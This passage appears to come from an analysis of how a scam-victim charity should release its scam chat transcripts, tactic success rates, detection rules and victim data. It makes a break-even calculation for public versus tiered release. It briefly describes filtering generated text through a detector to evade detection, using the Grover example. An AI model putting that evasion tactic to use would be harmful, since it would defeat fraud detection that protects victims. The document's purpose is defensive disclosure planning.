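The full transcripts would help inexperienced scammers most. Swire describes unskilled hackers who follow a step-by-step script and get stuck if step 23 fails. A transcript shows a beginner what to say when a victim hesitates, while a large scam operation already has thousands of its own. Yuan and colleagues withheld even artificial dialogues, and these chats come from real people, whose stories could identify them even without their names. Researchers still need the transcripts to build detectors, so the charity should give them access under a data use agreement and hold back perhaps 1,000 chats for testing.

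The success rates are mainly useful to the few organisations that can stop a payment or block an account, so a small group of members would get most of the benefit. The charity can still turn the findings into public advice. For example, if most victims paid only after moving to another app, it can warn people about requests to switch apps without publishing the success rate for every tactic.

Like Swire's hidden camera, the detection rules work better if they are kept secret, at least when scammers cannot easily test them. Shevlane and Dafoe give another reason to restrict them, using the example of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles. When Grover's own detector was used to discard the articles it could recognise, the remaining articles were harder to detect. A scammer with the charity's rules could filter messages in the same way. Members should change the rules regularly, like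 the owner who digs new pits. To address Park and Park's concern, the charity should invite a few independent researchers to test the rules and publish how often the rules flag innocent chats.

Nobody outside the charity needs the victim details, except perhaps police investigating a particular case. The charity should delete whatever it no longer needs so that nobody can steal it.

This arrangement would suit USENIX better than the NeurIPS datasets track. At USENIX, reviewers could read the transcripts in confidence, and the appendix could cite both adversarial risk and harm to the people studied. At NeurIPS, the 300 public excerpts would probably be too small a contribution, and the charity's new application process would not count as established.

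### The break-even sum

The table shows who could gain from each part but not whether the gains outweigh the harm. Suppose the charity is considering making everything except the victim details public. The scams in its catalogue cost people $10 million a year. Better detection would prevent 3% of that, or $300,000. If every offender learned to evade detection better, losses would rise by 10%, or $1 million, but only a share u of them would learn anything new. The yearly benefit is therefore:

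benefit = $300,000 − u × $1,000,000

Release reduces losses overall if 3% is greater than u times 10%, which means u must be below 0.3. Total losses don't affect this threshold, because they multiply both sides. If better detection prevented only 1% of losses, the threshold would fall to 0.1.

But the charity also has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing the available forms of disclosure with one another. If the tiers in the table preserved two-thirds of the benefit ($200,000) and limited u to 0.05, which costs $50,000, the tiered release would be worth $150,000 a year.

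| Share u who learn something new from public release | Benefit of public release | Benefit of tiered release |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| 0.2 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| 0.3 | $0 | $150,000 |
| 0.5 | −$200,000 | $150,000 |

Public release is better than publishing nothing up to u = 0.3, but better than tiered release only up to u = 0.15. A charity that used the 0.3 threshold could publish too much and still believe it had passed the test.

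The charity also has to decide how to weight offenders. Suppose 100 large operations cause 80% of the losses and already know everything in the catalogue, while 900 small scammers cause the other 20% and would all learn something. If every offender counts equally, u = 0.9, well above the threshold, but if they are weighted by losses, u = 0.2, which is below it. Weighting by losses is right here because the 10% is a share of losses.

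Shostack's objection also applies to u, because an estimate that is too low leads to a bad decision. The chats can help with the estimate. If 80% of the scammers in them already use a tactic, at most about 20% could learn it from the catalogue. If only 1% use it, up to 99% could, although many of them may already know about it and prefer something else. This check is rough because scammers whose victims reported them may differ from the rest.

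### What the sum leaves out

The benefit from better detection and the harm from evasion may fade at different rates. If u = 0.2, public release prevents $300,000 of losses in the first year and causes $200,000 of new ones. If the benefit then halves each year because scammers change their wording, while the harm stays constant, the release prevents $525,000 of losses over three years but causes $600,000, a net loss of $75,000. If instead the harm halves each year because banks keep changing their rules, while the benefit stays constant, the release has a net gain of $550,000. The charity should therefore ask its partners how often they can update their rules before it estimates anything else.

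The sum also omits the victims' privacy. If each of the 5,000 victims had a 1% chance of being recognised, we would expect about 50 to be recognised. Valuing each case at $2,000 would add $100,000 to the costs and lower the first-year threshold from 0.3 to 0.2. But a victim who has hidden the loss from their family might not accept any amount of money, and most of the benefits would go to other people. It would be fairer to set a limit on the risk of recognition first and do the sum only for releases that stay below it.

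Two other effects could change the result. The catalogue could increase losses by drawing in people who have never run a scam, and u covers only existing offenders. A detector trained on the chats could also interrupt honest conversations, wasting customers' and banks' time even when nobody loses money.

Finally, the calculation assumes that u is known and the decision is reversible. Suppose the charity thinks u is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. Publishing now would either gain or lose $200,000 a year, for an average of zero. If six months of work with police and bank investigators could show which value is right, the charity could publish only in the good case and gain an average of $100,000 a year. During those six months it could already run the tiered release, which has a net benefit on these figures at either value of u.
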